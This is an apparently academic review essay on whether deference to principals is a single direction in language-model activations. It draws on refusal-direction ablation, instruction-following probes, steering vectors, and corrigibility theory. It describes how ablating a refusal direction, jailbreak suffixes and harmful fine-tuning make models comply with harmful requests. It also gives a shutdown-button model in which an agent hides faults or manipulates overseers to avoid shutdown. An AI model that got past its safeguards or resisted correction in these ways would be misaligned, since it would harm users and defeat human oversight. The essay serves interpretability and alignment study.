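Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, offer a way to remove part of this confound. They gave five Qwen3.5 models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each question twice. The first version asked for the usual answer. The second asked the model to pick an incorrect option, report the opposite of a review's sentiment, or give twice the answer to a sum. Their main measure uses only questions that the model got right the first time:

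failure rate = P(gives the ordinary answer when told not to | solved the ordinary question)

The smallest model failed on 96% of school reading-comprehension questions, while the largest failed on 4%. The small model kept choosing the right option after the instruction to choose another, so it did not fail because it could not answer the questions.

Following an instruction to answer incorrectly is closer to deference than following a keyword rule, because the instruction conflicts with what the model would otherwise do. But it still doesn't separate willingness from ability. The five models differ mainly in size and share a training recipe, so it would be odd if only the large ones had become willing to give wrong answers on request. A simpler explanation is that small models are less able to override a strong habit. They may also miss the word "incorrect". Wording affected the failure rate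 most in the 4B and 9B models, which were partway between ignoring the instruction and following it.

The measure also misses some failures because it counts only the ordinary answer as a failure. A model that picks at random among four options would appear to follow the instruction three times out of four. Larger models also don't always follow instructions better. On MultiArith, a set of 180 arithmetic problems, the 27B model was the most accurate of the five but ignored the request to double the answer more often than the 9B model did.

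*Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder et al., 2026) separates following an instruction from answering correctly. It measures "instructional accuracy", which is whether an answer is of the type the instruction asked for, even if it is wrong. If the model must say whether a penguin can fly, "yes" is an acceptable type of answer and "black" is not. A model that understood the request and tried to meet it but lacked the knowledge therefore still gets credit.

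Neither paper trains a probe on its improved labels, but doing so would be a reasonable next step from Heo and colleagues' work. Researchers could use only instructions that the model has shown it can carry out, give it a reason not to, and test whether its activations predict whether it will comply. They already have something close to this for refusal, because a chat model that refuses to explain a fraud scheme can often explain it once they ablate the refusal direction. For the instruction-following dimension, they have no comparable evidence that the model could have complied and didn't.

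### General probes against specialised ones

Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, looked for a general representation more directly. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B, with nine tasks ranging from character counts and valid JSON to sentiment and formality. They trained a specialised probe for each task and a general probe on all nine. If models had one signal for "this satisfies the instruction", the general probe should do about as well as the specialised ones.

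The general probe was somewhat less accurate than the nine specialised probes. Averaged over layers, token positions and types of probe, its accuracy was 0.72 in Llama, 0.68 in Gemma and 0.63 in Qwen, compared with means of about 0.76, 0.75 and 0.71 for the specialised probes. These gaps are modest, and a general probe trained on all nine tasks could do fairly well by combining several unrelated signals, so this comparison alone is only weak evidence about whether the tasks share a single signal.

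A more informative test applies a probe trained on one task to data from another. Transfer was weak overall, with exceptions for some pairs of tasks. In Llama, the topic probe reached accuracies of 0.78 to 0.87 on the sentiment and word-exclusion tasks. The probes also became accurate at different depths. Those for character counts, word counts, JSON and word exclusion passed 0.9 accuracy within the first layers, while those for topic, sentiment and toxicity peaked much later. A common signal could still exist, but the model would have to compute it after these separate checks.

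Rocchetti and Ferrara also tried removing information from the activations. They trained a linear classifier on one task, deleted the direction it used, and repeated this until no classifier exceeded 55% accuracy. They then measured how much accuracy the probes for other tasks lost. Most of the effects were confined to particular pairs of tasks, and deleting the directions the general probe used had little effect on most of the specialised probes. They call this causal ablation, but unlike the directional ablation in the refusal work, it only measures the accuracy of other probes. The model never writes an answer with the information removed, so the experiment can't show what the model's behaviour depends on.

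The design also limits what we can conclude about models' willingness to follow instructions, because the models did not produce the answers during the experiment. Rocchetti and Ferrara collected texts in advance, fed them in after the prompts, and created failures by swapping texts between prompts. For example, a sentence that correctly answered a request for 20 words became a failed answer to a request for five. The labels therefore mark whether a text matches an instruction, and a model could represent that accurately whether or not it would have followed the instruction itself.

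Rocchetti and Ferrara's use of pre-written answers explains an apparent conflict with Heo and colleagues. Rocchetti and Ferrara found that probes were at chance until the answer began, and they conclude that models monitor their compliance as they write instead of planning for it. But activations before the answer depend only on the prompt, which could not reveal which pre-written answer would follow. We should therefore expect the probes to be at chance even if the models do plan. In Heo and colleagues' experiment, the models wrote their own answers, so the first-token activations could at least carry information about whether the models would comply.

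The remaining evidence is about recognition. Even when a model only has to represent that a text fits its instruction, it appears to do so differently for length, wording and tone. Llama, the largest of the three models, had the best general probe. Rocchetti and Ferrara think this is because larger models organise their separate skills better, not because a common signal develops with scale, but three models from three different families are too few to settle the question.

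### One steering vector per instruction

Steering offers another way to look for something shared across instructions. Stolfo and colleagues computed a separate vector for each instruction and did not try to find a general direction. They took pairs of prompts that were identical except that one included the instruction, such as a request for facts about Lionel Messi with and without a demand for valid JSON, and averaged the difference in activations at the last token. They did this for 12 format instructions and 19 instructions about which language to use, with Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

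For format instructions, they chose the strength separately for each activation x:

c = z − x · u

Here u is the unit vector for the instruction, and z is the average projection on u when the instruction is present. Adding c·u moves each activation along u so that its projection equals z.

When the prompt contained no instruction, steering with the vectors raised the share of answers that met the format constraint from about 10% to about 30%. When the prompt included the instruction, accuracy without steering was already between 60% and 90%, and steering helped noticeably in two of the four models. Stolfo and colleagues also combined vectors for format and length, which suggests that the vectors are at least partly independent.

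The JSON vector makes curly brackets and the word "json" more likely, and the Urdu vector does the same for "Pakistan" and "Islam". These vectors therefore seem to encode the content of an instruction, or what the answer should look like, rather than a disposition to do what the user asks. When the model writes JSON because of an added vector, nobody has asked it for JSON, so there is no instruction to defer to. Strong steering results of this kind could be consistent with any theory of deference.

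Heo and colleagues' contrast is more relevant to deference because the instruction is always present and only whether the model follows it differs. Stolfo and colleagues compute each vector by comparing prompts with and without an instruction. If averaging these vectors over many instructions revealed a shared component, it could therefore represent only the presence of an instruction, which a model needs to represent whether it obeys or not.

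Even within a single type of instruction, moving the activations along a fixed direction doesn't reproduce the full effect of writing the instruction in the prompt. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering could induce five constraints that the prompt leaves out, such as answering in one sentence or ending with "Hope this helps!". In all three models, writing the instruction in the prompt worked better than every steering method for which the paper reports results.

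One possible reason for this failure to transfer is that a single vector mixes several finer features. *SAIF* (2025) takes this view and breaks instruction vectors down with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an activation as a combination of many learned features (latents), few of which are active on any one input. In principle, this could show whether different instructions use the same latents. Finer features don't necessarily improve control, though, and Cai and colleagues warn that manipulating individual latents can have limited or unstable effects.

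### A common route through different components

Two 2026 papers study the mechanisms that models use to process instructions, and both find that some of these mechanisms are shared. Bigoulaeva and colleagues studied OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, whose developers released versions from before and after each stage of training. They copied the activation at the last token of an instruction, such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym", into a run where the model saw only the input, in this case an adjective. This helped the model produce the right answer, so the activation contains a usable summary of the instruction, which they call an instruction vector.

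A linear probe could identify which of the eight tasks an instruction vector belonged to with over 98% accuracy, even across 200 rewordings of an instruction. But the vectors did not combine linearly. Copying activations from two layers together often helped more than the sum of copying each alone. When the task was to say whether an animal can fly, copying layers 3 and 7 together had a large effect, while copying either alone had a much smaller one. The researchers mainly measured this by the reciprocal of the correct token's rank, which exaggerates such patterns because moving from 50th to 10th place adds only 0.08, while moving from 50th to first adds 0.98. They saw a similar pattern in the model's raw scores for the token, so the choice of measure probably doesn't fully explain the result.

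If they are right, steering or ablation at one layer can understate how much an instruction vector matters. A researcher might test a candidate deference direction one layer at a time, see little effect, and wrongly reject it. This is a reason to be cautious about negative results, including those on instruction-following, but it isn't evidence for a general direction, because the probe's strong results come from separating one task from another.

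In the 1B models, Bigoulaeva and colleagues also traced which attention heads carried information from the instruction to the answer. The active heads were nearly the same for several tasks in the first layers but differed in later layers. They conclude that general circuits build the instruction vector, which then selects a circuit suited to the task. Before instruction training, the model could already build such vectors but didn't use them to select circuits in this way. The processing shared across tasks therefore happens while the model identifies the instruction.

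Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, asked where training writes the ability to follow instructions into a model's weights. They began with a base model and its instruction-tuned version and extracted a direction for an instruction by comparing prompts with and without it. They then copied one component's weights from the tuned model into the base model and measured how much closer the base model's activations came to that direction. With s standing for the similarity between the activations and the direction, the score for a component is:

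share of the gap restored = (s after copying − s in the base model) / (s in the tuned model − s in the base model)

In Llama models from 3 to 13 billion parameters, the results suggest that instruction-following has three stages. Neurons in shallow layers supply the signal, attention heads in the middle layers collect and route it, and later neurons turn it into text. The important heads attend unusually strongly to the words of the instruction. Most of the analysis used one constraint, writing entirely in English capitals, but five others, including avoiding commas and adding a title, showed a similar division of labour.

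The components that carry out these stages differ between constraints, with limited overlap in the most important heads and neurons across the six constraints. When Sun and colleagues restored the 2,000 shallow neurons that mattered most for one constraint, performance usually recovered most on that constraint, with smaller gains on others. They describe this as a common template that the model fills with partly task-specific components.

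A model can process two constraints through the same three stages without having a single variable that a researcher could increase to make it follow both. But the smaller gains on other constraints suggest that some neurons help with more than one constraint, so the circuits aren't entirely separate.

Sun and colleagues used these six constraints because the remaining IFEval tasks gave directions too weak to support the analysis. This choice should, if anything, have favoured finding a shared direction, yet each constraint largely needed its own components. All six concern layout, punctuation or capital letters, which leaves open whether a model would use the same mechanisms for an instruction it had some reason to resist.

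## Three readings of the two findings

One direction controls most refusals in each of 13 chat models, while the instruction-following dimension does not carry over to other types of instruction. A reader asking whether deference is a single variable could treat these results as a precedent for a deference direction, as evidence against one, or as mostly irrelevant. Arditi et al. and Heo et al. argue for none of these readings, since they make claims only about refusal and instruction-following.

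### Refusal as a precedent

The case for expecting a deference direction goes like this:

1. Safety training gives chat models a broad disposition to refuse harmful requests, on subjects from fraud to medical advice.
2. In all five model families that Arditi's group tested, one direction was enough to control most of this disposition.
3. The families come from different companies, which used different methods of safety training. The natural abstraction hypothesis would lead us to expect this kind of recurrence.
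4. Deference is another broad disposition that training instils. It may even be simpler, since a model can recognise whose instruction it has received without knowing what counts as harm in every field.
5. So a single direction probably controls deference too.

Part of the appeal is that refusal didn't look like a promising candidate either. Harmful requests have little in common on the surface, so a sceptic could have argued that a model must handle fraud and medical advice separately. Arditi and colleagues also cite earlier work that found directions for truth, humour, sentiment, topic and the language of a text. But this track record probably looks better than it should, because researchers who search for a direction and fail are less likely to publish. Heo and colleagues, whose search is the most closely related to deference, did publish a partial failure.

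The third premise supports less than it seems to. The natural abstraction hypothesis is about which concepts different systems learn. Two systems could learn the same concept without either storing it along a single direction, so the hypothesis doesn't imply that single directions will recur. Arditi's group also extracted a separate direction from each of the 13 models, which shows that the method works across models but not that the directions encode the same concept.

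Recurrence is evidence for a deference variable only to the extent that we would not have expected it anyway. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that deference is a single variable, and a 90% chance of the refusal result if it is. She might still think the result had an 80% chance if it isn't, because the companies all train their models to refuse similar requests in similar words. The result should then raise her estimate only from 30% to about 33%. If she had thought the result much less likely without a deference variable, say 30%, her estimate should rise to about 56%. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely the refusal result would be without a deference variable.

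The weakest premise is the fourth, that deference resembles refusal in the relevant way. In the refusal experiments, one kind of input (harmful content) led to one kind of output (an answer that usually opens with a stock phrase). But deference can mean writing fewer words, giving up a correct answer, declining a request or letting engineers retrain the system, so a single direction for it would have to act on very different behaviours.

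The instruction-following result also counts against the fourth premise. A probe trained on four types of instruction could not predict success on a fifth, and when the fifth type was forbidden words, the probe for Mistral-7B did slightly worse than chance. The probe's training had confounds, but the five types resemble one another far more than a word limit resembles a shutdown order.

### One request and two principals

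The refusal finding can also serve as an argument against a single deference variable:

1. If one variable controls deference, turning it down makes a model defer less to everyone.
2. When a user asks for something that the developer's policy forbids, a model that refuses defers to the developer, and a model that complies defers to the user.
3. Ablating the refusal direction makes the model comply.
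4. So ablation makes the model defer less to the developer and more to the user, and no single variable could do both.

Suppose a user asks for an email that imitates a bank and collects passwords, which the company that trained the model forbids. The unedited model refuses, as the company wants. After ablation, it writes the email for the user despite the company's rule.

But the example guarantees this result. Only one of the two parties can get what they want, so anything that changes the answer helps one at the other's expense, even if the model chooses at random. The best reply to the argument starts from this point and holds that deference might be one variable applied to a ranking of principals, the parties whose wishes count. The ranking determines whose wishes matter most, and the variable determines how much they matter compared with everything else that influences the answer.

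Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system that would work this way. If its principal had told it to be a harmless assistant, it would refuse to design a bioweapon for an ordinary user. If the principal asked for the weapon, it would check several times that he understood the consequences and then obey. The same disposition would produce refusal or compliance depending on who asked.

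A toy model shows what this reply implies. Let each party's wish be +1 for compliance, −1 for refusal and 0 for no view, and give the developer twice the user's weight:

log-odds of complying = D × (6 × developer's wish + 3 × user's wish)

D is the strength of deference, normally 1. For the email, the sum is −6 + 3 = −3, which gives a 5% chance of compliance. For a question about the benefits of yoga, which the developer has no view on, the sum is +3, which gives a 95% chance. The table shows the effect of several changes.

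| Change to the model | Complies with the email request | Complies with the yoga request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 95% |
| D lowered to 0 | 50% | 50% |
| D raised to 2 | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| Developer's wish erased | 95% | 95% |
| Developer's objection present in both cases | 5% | 5% |

Arditi and colleagues' results resemble the last two rows. Ablating the refusal direction made the models comply with harmful requests but left nearly all their ordinary abilities intact, as if it had erased an objection. Steering toward it made them refuse harmless requests, as if it had added an objection. Neither result looks like a change in D. A model with a higher D should be more willing to answer a question about yoga, but the steered model refused.

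The yoga refusal is hard to explain if the direction encodes deference to somebody. The user wanted an answer, and the developer had trained the model to give one, so the steered model went against both. The refusal makes more sense if the direction signals that something about the request is objectionable, whether or not anyone objects. A deference variable could take this signal as one of its inputs.

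The opposite effects are good evidence that the refusal direction isn't a general deference variable, but they don't show that no such variable exists elsewhere in the model. The ranking reply has a weakness, though, because anyone who chooses the ranking after seeing the results can explain almost any pattern. When only one party has a view, lowering D should make the model less likely to follow a user's word limit, a developer's house style and an engineer's correction.

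The second premise, which treats a refusal as deference to the developer, also has a problem. The developer takes no part in the conversation, and the refusal might be a habit that no longer depends on what the developer wants. Similarly, someone who learned at school not to steal isn't deferring to his teacher every time he walks past a shop. One test would be whether the model stops refusing when the developer changes its instructions, for example by authorising fake phishing emails for staff training. Harms worries about models that fail this kind of test. He argues that a system trained directly never to violate copyright may become attached to that rule when it should treat the rule as a means to what its principal wants. If deference means letting a human's instruction settle the matter, a model that keeps refusing after the developer changes its instructions to allow the request is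 failing to defer.

### A handle that need not be a concept

The most deflationary reading denies that the two findings tell us much about deference at all:

1. An intervention can control a behaviour without acting on the concept that the model uses to decide.
2. Arditi's group selected each refusal direction for its effect on behaviour, so we know what it does better than what it means.
3. The instruction-following dimension measures something else, namely whether a model succeeds in meeting a harmless constraint.
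4. Neither group varied who gave the instruction or asked a model to accept a correction.
5. So the findings say little about whether deference is a single variable.

A kitchen fuse shows how the first premise could be true. Removing the fuse turns off every light in the kitchen and replacing it turns them back on, so it passes tests much like ablation and steering, but it has nothing to do with why somebody wanted the light on. Arditi and colleagues cite two earlier groups who hold that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

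The third premise matters because people tend to cite the two findings together, as if each made the other more credible. But a model could have either direction without the other. Their effects also differ in size. The refusal direction has a very large effect on what models do, while steering along the instruction-following dimension changes only a few answers in a hundred.

A researcher could fairly easily check whether the two directions are related. Both groups studied the Llama-2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, so it would be possible to extract both directions from the same model, measure the cosine similarity between them, and test whether steering along one affects the other behaviour. A high similarity could be misleading, though, because both directions might partly encode how unusual a prompt is.

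The first premise is the weakest, at least as applied to refusal. The refusal direction is more closely connected to the model's own processing than a fuse is to anyone's reasons for wanting light. In one small model, a nonsense string that prevented refusal also lowered activations along the direction, which suggests that the network uses the direction, whatever it represents.

The deflationary reading's claim that the findings have "little bearing" is also too strong if the aim is to control models. A developer could use a single direction to monitor or adjust deference even if that direction didn't match any human concept. The refusal finding shows that a broad behaviour can have such a direction. The deflationary reading is therefore more convincing as a warning against the word "concept" than as a reason to expect that no such direction exists for deference.

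### The older dispute about corrigibility

Researchers debated whether accepting correction is one simple thing long before anyone looked for it in activations. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists at least four requirements for a corrigible system. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it and any new systems it builds.

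They studied these requirements using a small problem about an agent with a shutdown button. The agent maximises expected utility. If nobody presses the button, its utility is the value of its ordinary task. If somebody does, it gets a reward c for shutting down and less for carrying on, and c is difficult to choose.

Suppose the task is worth 10 and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent can give up 1 unit of task value to hide a fault, which lowers the probability of a press to 0.1. Its expected utilities are:

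leave things alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c = 5 + 0.5c

hide the fault: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × c = 8.1 + 0.1c

Hiding the fault is better whenever c is below 7.75. Suppose the agent could instead give up 1 unit to alarm the programmers, raising the probability of a press to 0.9. The expected value of doing so is 0.9 + 0.9c, which is higher than that of doing nothing whenever c is above 10.25. So the agent prevents shutdown when c is too low and provokes it when c is too high. Soares and colleagues prove a general version of both results. In their simplest setting, making c equal to the most the agent could get if nobody pressed the button, which is 10 here, removes both incentives.

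That makes the agent indifferent to the button, but also leaves it with no reason to spend effort keeping the button working. The group set out five conditions for a good solution, including that any agents the system creates must also obey shutdown, and knew of no utility function that met all five.

This result should make us careful about treating deference as a quantity to maximise. If a network had a shutdown direction, strong steering along it might produce a system that seeks shutdown instead of merely accepting it. Soares and colleagues also warn against adding restraints to a system that still has reasons to resist. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. Steering a model towards deference while its training pushes the other way seems open to the same objection.

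Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the paper's four authors, has since argued that corrigibility conflicts with goal-directed reasoning. A machine can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to stay on, and a system that gets better at pursuing goals in general will tend to learn that reason too. He compares making a system corrigible to training one that has learned arithmetic to answer 555 when asked for 222 + 222. The training might work on familiar problems, but he expects it to fail on unfamiliar ones.

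Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, took a much more hopeful view in 2017. He considered an AI that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. When she presses the off switch, it turns off because she wants it to, so it needs no special shutdown machinery. He thinks even a system that understands little else about human values could easily predict that people want their off switches to work and don't want to be misled. A system with a slightly wrong picture of her preferences would also predict that she wants the error fixed, and would help her fix it. Christiano therefore expects corrigibility to form a broad "basin of attraction", in which nearly corrigible systems become more so. He gave roughly even odds that corrigibility is a clean concept that people can state in advance and that matters for analysing AI systems.

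If Christiano is right, a deference direction might be the wrong thing to look for. The model would behave corrigibly because it predicts what its overseer wants and has a general tendency to act on that prediction. Ablating the part that represents the overseer's wishes would change whether the model accepts shutdown, even though nothing in the model would be specifically about deference.

Harms (2024), in *0. CAST*, comes closest to saying that the different kinds of deference have a single source. He now considers corrigibility one fairly simple property that produces obedience, caution, openness, low impact and willingness to accept shutdown and modification, rather than the grab-bag of desirable properties he once thought it was. Because the idea is simple, he expects existing methods could train an AI to imitate it fairly well in familiar settings. He disagrees with Christiano that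 corrigibility would emerge automatically from training on people's immediate preferences, and proposes making it the system's only overriding goal.

Harms accepts some of Yudkowsky's argument. He believes corrigibility is a natural concept, but he takes seriously the separate question of whether it goes against what a system learns as it becomes more capable. The distinction matters for experiments on activations because a model could represent corrigibility clearly enough for a probe to find it and still behave in ways that ignore it, much as a person can understand obedience without being obedient. Only interventions on behaviour could distinguish a model that merely represents corrigibility from one that also acts on it.

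The evidence for Harms's optimism is thin. According to Wilbin's write-up of an interview recorded in October 2025, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had tested his proposal. He has also added a note to *0. CAST* reporting that his mathematical definition of corrigibility "failed catastrophically". Jeremy Gillen's essay *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) criticises both Christiano's and Harms's versions of the basin argument. Harms credits Gillen with changing his mind, and now says the metaphor hides the possibility that a system can behave almost corrigibly but still need very large changes, perhaps even a different architecture, to become fully corrigible.

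John Wentworth traces his disagreement with Yudkowsky to natural abstraction. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he guesses that Yudkowsky "basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis" and expects AIs to think in concepts alien to ours, at least where it matters. Wentworth says that if he changed his own view on this one point, the rest of his views would look much like Yudkowsky's. The disagreement is about concepts in general, so applying it to human intent or deference requires the further premise that these are among the concepts the structure of the world favours.

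Yudkowsky replied that more of the disagreement is probably about something else. Even if an AI had a concept close to the one its builders intended, he doubts that machine learning could robustly point the AI at it. *Convergence of abstractions* is more hopeful about such pointing, but calls it far from a sufficient plan for building safe superintelligence. Both comments weaken the inference from "the model has a deference direction" to "developers can make the model deferential".

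The two findings can't settle this dispute, because it is about systems that plan towards goals and might have reasons to resist correction. Arditi's and Heo's groups tested chat models on single prompts, and Harms thinks the leading companies aren't training their models for corrigibility. So if researchers found no deference direction in such models, that would be only weak evidence against his view. Yudkowsky's worry about unfamiliar situations would remain even if they did find one.

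### What each reading predicts

The three readings predict different experimental results. If the refusal direction turned out to represent harm, it would be a precedent for finding concepts about the content of requests, but a much weaker precedent for finding dispositions such as deference. The precedent argument is therefore strongest if the direction represents refusal itself.

In an instructed refusal, a model declines a request, even a harmless one, because the prompt contains an instruction to do so. Suppose a user tells the model to decline any question about cooking, then asks for a soup recipe. If the model refuses using the same direction that it uses for the phishing email, it uses that direction to follow both the user's instruction and the developer's policy. That would fit the precedent reading and would be hard to explain if the direction is tied to the developer's policy.

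Comparing deference to different parties is the most direct test, provided each case isolates one party's wishes. The table lists the ranking reply separately because it differs from the counter-evidence reading on this point. The little-bearing reading rules out the fewest results, so it is the hardest to refute and gains the least support from a result that fits it.

| Reading | What does the refusal direction represent? | Do different refusals share it? | Does deference to different parties share a direction? |
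|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Refusal itself, whatever the reason for it | Yes, including instructed refusals | Yes |
| Counter-evidence | Something tied to the developer's policy, such as harm | Safety refusals do, but instructed refusals need not | No, the directions are separate or opposed |
| Counter-evidence, with the ranking reply | An objection that feeds into the ranking | Only refusals that depend on that kind of objection | Yes for how strongly the model defers, no for whose wishes count |
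| Little bearing | Possibly a mixture with no simple name | It may depend on the prompts and the method | The two findings give no reason to expect either answer |

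## Whether the refusal direction represents refusal, harm or neither

Because Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones, their direction could represent harm, the decision to decline, or a mixture of the two. If it represents harm, it is a weaker precedent for deference, because a model can detect harm without representing who is asking or who would object, just as a spam filter detects spam without deferring to anyone. If it represents the decision to decline, it would show that a chat model combines many considerations about a request into one variable that determines its behavior, although it still wouldn't show whose wishes led to the decision.

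A direction controls a behaviour if changing the activations along it changes the behaviour. It represents a concept if the projection onto it tracks that concept, even when the concept and its usual correlates do not occur together, and if later layers use the projection as information about the concept. Ablation and steering establish control, but to find out whether a direction represents harm or refusal, researchers need harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

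### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected both kinds of request for Llama-2-chat 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They compared activations at two points in the prompt, the last token of the user's instruction and the last of the template tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. A model can use the whole instruction at either point.

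Zhao and colleagues first deleted the template tokens. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. The researchers suggest that the models may not form a refusal signal until they process these tokens. But all three models still refused most requests, so the template tokens strengthen refusal without being essential to it. Some of the drop may also come from the unfamiliar format, since developers train chat models with the template.

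Next, they computed two centres at each token and layer, the average activation for harmful requests that the model refused and the average for harmless requests that it answered. They scored every other activation h by which centre it was closer to:

s = cos(h, refused-harmful centre) − cos(h, answered-harmless centre)

Harmless requests that the model refused and harmful requests that it answered show what each token encodes. For example, Llama-3 refused to explain how to "strangle options", a trading strategy, presumably because of the verb. At the last instruction token, the refused harmless requests were closer to the harmless centre, and the answered harmful requests were mostly closer to the harmful centre. At the last template token, requests instead grouped by whether the model refused them.

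The grouping at the instruction token has a possible confound. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, a set of innocent questions with alarming words, and so did some of the harmless requests that were answered. Questions from the same test might have similar activations because they are phrased similarly. Researchers have to intervene on the activations to rule this out.

### The reply inversion task

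Zhao and colleagues computed two differences in means. They call the one at the last instruction token the harmfulness direction and the one at the last template token the refusal direction. The refusal direction closely resembles Arditi's, although Arditi's group chose the best of several template positions. The cosine similarity between Zhao's two directions was only about 0.1 in Llama-2.

Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Llama-3 refused up to 94% of them with the harmfulness direction added and up to 100% with the refusal direction added, though the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. We can't tell from this experiment what the directions represent, because a model would give the same reply to a question about yoga whether it had come to treat yoga as dangerous or just had a stronger tendency to refuse.

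The researchers therefore added a question after each request, such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Judging a request harmful should now produce "Certainly", while a tendency to refuse should still produce "No". The table compares the two hypotheses with the results for Qwen2.

| Request | Change to the activations | Expected if the direction encodes harm | Expected if it encodes refusal | Result |
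|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Add harmfulness direction | "Certainly" | "No" | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Subtract harmfulness direction | "No" | "Certainly" | Shifts to "No" |
| Harmless | Add refusal direction | "Certainly" | "No" | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmless | Subtract refusal direction | "No" | "Certainly" | Tends to shift to "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Subtract refusal direction | "No" | "Certainly" | Stays "Certainly" |

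This is causal evidence because the researchers kept the request and the question fixed and changed only the activations. The usual correlation between harmful requests and refusals can't explain why the two directions push the answer in opposite ways.

Results where the model's answer stays the same are weaker evidence, because the direction may have had no effect. The most informative result for the refusal direction comes from subtracting it on harmless requests. If the direction encoded harm, subtracting it should have made the model even more likely to answer that the request was harmless. Instead, the model tended to answer that the request could cause harm, which makes sense if subtracting the direction made it more likely to say yes.

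The comparison is flawed because, as the paper's appendix explains, Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the extra question, but added the refusal direction to every token, including the template. When they added the refusal direction only to the instruction tokens, it had almost no effect. The opposite effects might therefore depend partly on where they intervened, because a change just before the answer can push the model directly towards "No". A fairer test would apply each direction in both places. Still, if the refusal direction encoded harm, adding it to the instruction tokens should have had some effect. The forced choice between two words may also matter, since *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* found that a required answer format can suppress refusal by itself.

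*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) repeated the test of the harmfulness direction with newer models. Adding the direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it flipped 23% in the first test but none in a stricter test that compared it with random directions of equal length. The causal evidence that this direction encodes harm is therefore stronger for the Qwen models than for Llama.

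### When refusal disappears but the harm signal remains

Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, are another way to separate the two signals. Zhao and colleagues found that nonsense suffixes and role-playing templates generally lowered the refusal score at the template tokens, while the harm score at the instruction often stayed high. In some cases, persuasive rewording lowered the harm score as well.

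They then fine-tuned models on between 50 and 400 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to accept harmful requests outside the training examples, but their harm scores hardly changed. The training seems to have altered how the models responded to harmful requests much more than whether they detected the harm.

A follow-up experiment complicates this. After fine-tuning, the researchers took the difference in activations at the last template token between harmless requests and harmful ones that the model now accepted. If activations there tracked only whether the model refused, this difference should have been unrelated to refusal. Yet adding it to the model's activations on harmless requests still produced many refusals. Perhaps the fine-tuned model still forms a refusal signal too weak to change the answer, or perhaps the template tokens also carry information about harm.

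The harmfulness direction may not represent harm in general either, because a general concept of harm should transfer better than this direction did in two tests. In the reply inversion task, subtracting a direction derived from hateful and violent requests made Qwen2 answer "No" to all the test requests of that kind. Subtracting a direction derived from requests about political campaigning did so for only 32%. Zhao and colleagues also used the harm scores to detect unsafe prompts. The Qwen2 version caught 75% of persuasive jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model built for the purpose. But on ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages, it caught only 34.0% of the unsafe ones, while Llama Guard 3 caught 47.2%.

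Refusal directions vary less with the subject of the request than harmfulness directions do. The refusal direction for hateful and violent requests had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with those for other categories, compared with 0.6 for the corresponding harmfulness direction. This fits the idea that many kinds of harm lead to a similar refusal signal. Zhao and colleagues call their paper an existence proof and warn that the result may not hold for models larger than the 7- and 8-billion-parameter ones they tested.

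### What refusal depends on in newer models

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds a similar separation by depth in a multilingual mixture-of-experts model. Harmful and harmless requests were easiest to tell apart in the middle layers, where the harm directions for different languages nearly coincided. The change in activations that accompanied refusal was almost at right angles to the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10. This change grew about sixfold between layers 11 and 18. *HARC* (2026) finds that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B diverge most in the late layers.

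These angles also depend on how researchers build the directions. In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson reports a cosine of 0.16 between the harmfulness direction at the instruction and the refusal direction at a later position. When both directions came from the instruction token, where the two contrasts use overlapping prompts, the cosine was 0.977 after rescaling. Depending on which number they saw, a reader could conclude that harm and refusal are unrelated or that they are the same.

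Reblitz-Richardson also investigated what information OLMo-3 7B uses to decide whether to refuse, with 42 pairs of matched requests that call for opposite moral judgments. Copying activations from one request in a pair to the other shifted both the model's moral judgment and its refusal signal. Reblitz-Richardson then copied only the part of the activations that lay along a few directions for moral content, and measured how much of the full shift remained.

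With one such direction, almost none of the shift in either signal remained. With 16, the share remaining reached 0.66 for moral judgment but levelled off at about 0.24 for refusal, slightly below the 0.33 for refusal with a single harm direction. Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore seems to depend on a narrow harm signal and only slightly on what the model represents about right and wrong. The sample was too small to establish statistically that the shares for moral judgment and refusal differ.

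In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the shares were 0.85 for refusal and 0.79 for judgment, so refusal seems to use moral content broadly. Ablating refusal also lowered the accuracy of Llama's moral judgments from 0.75 to 0.60, but barely changed OLMo-3's. The clean separation between judging and refusing may therefore not hold for chat models in general.

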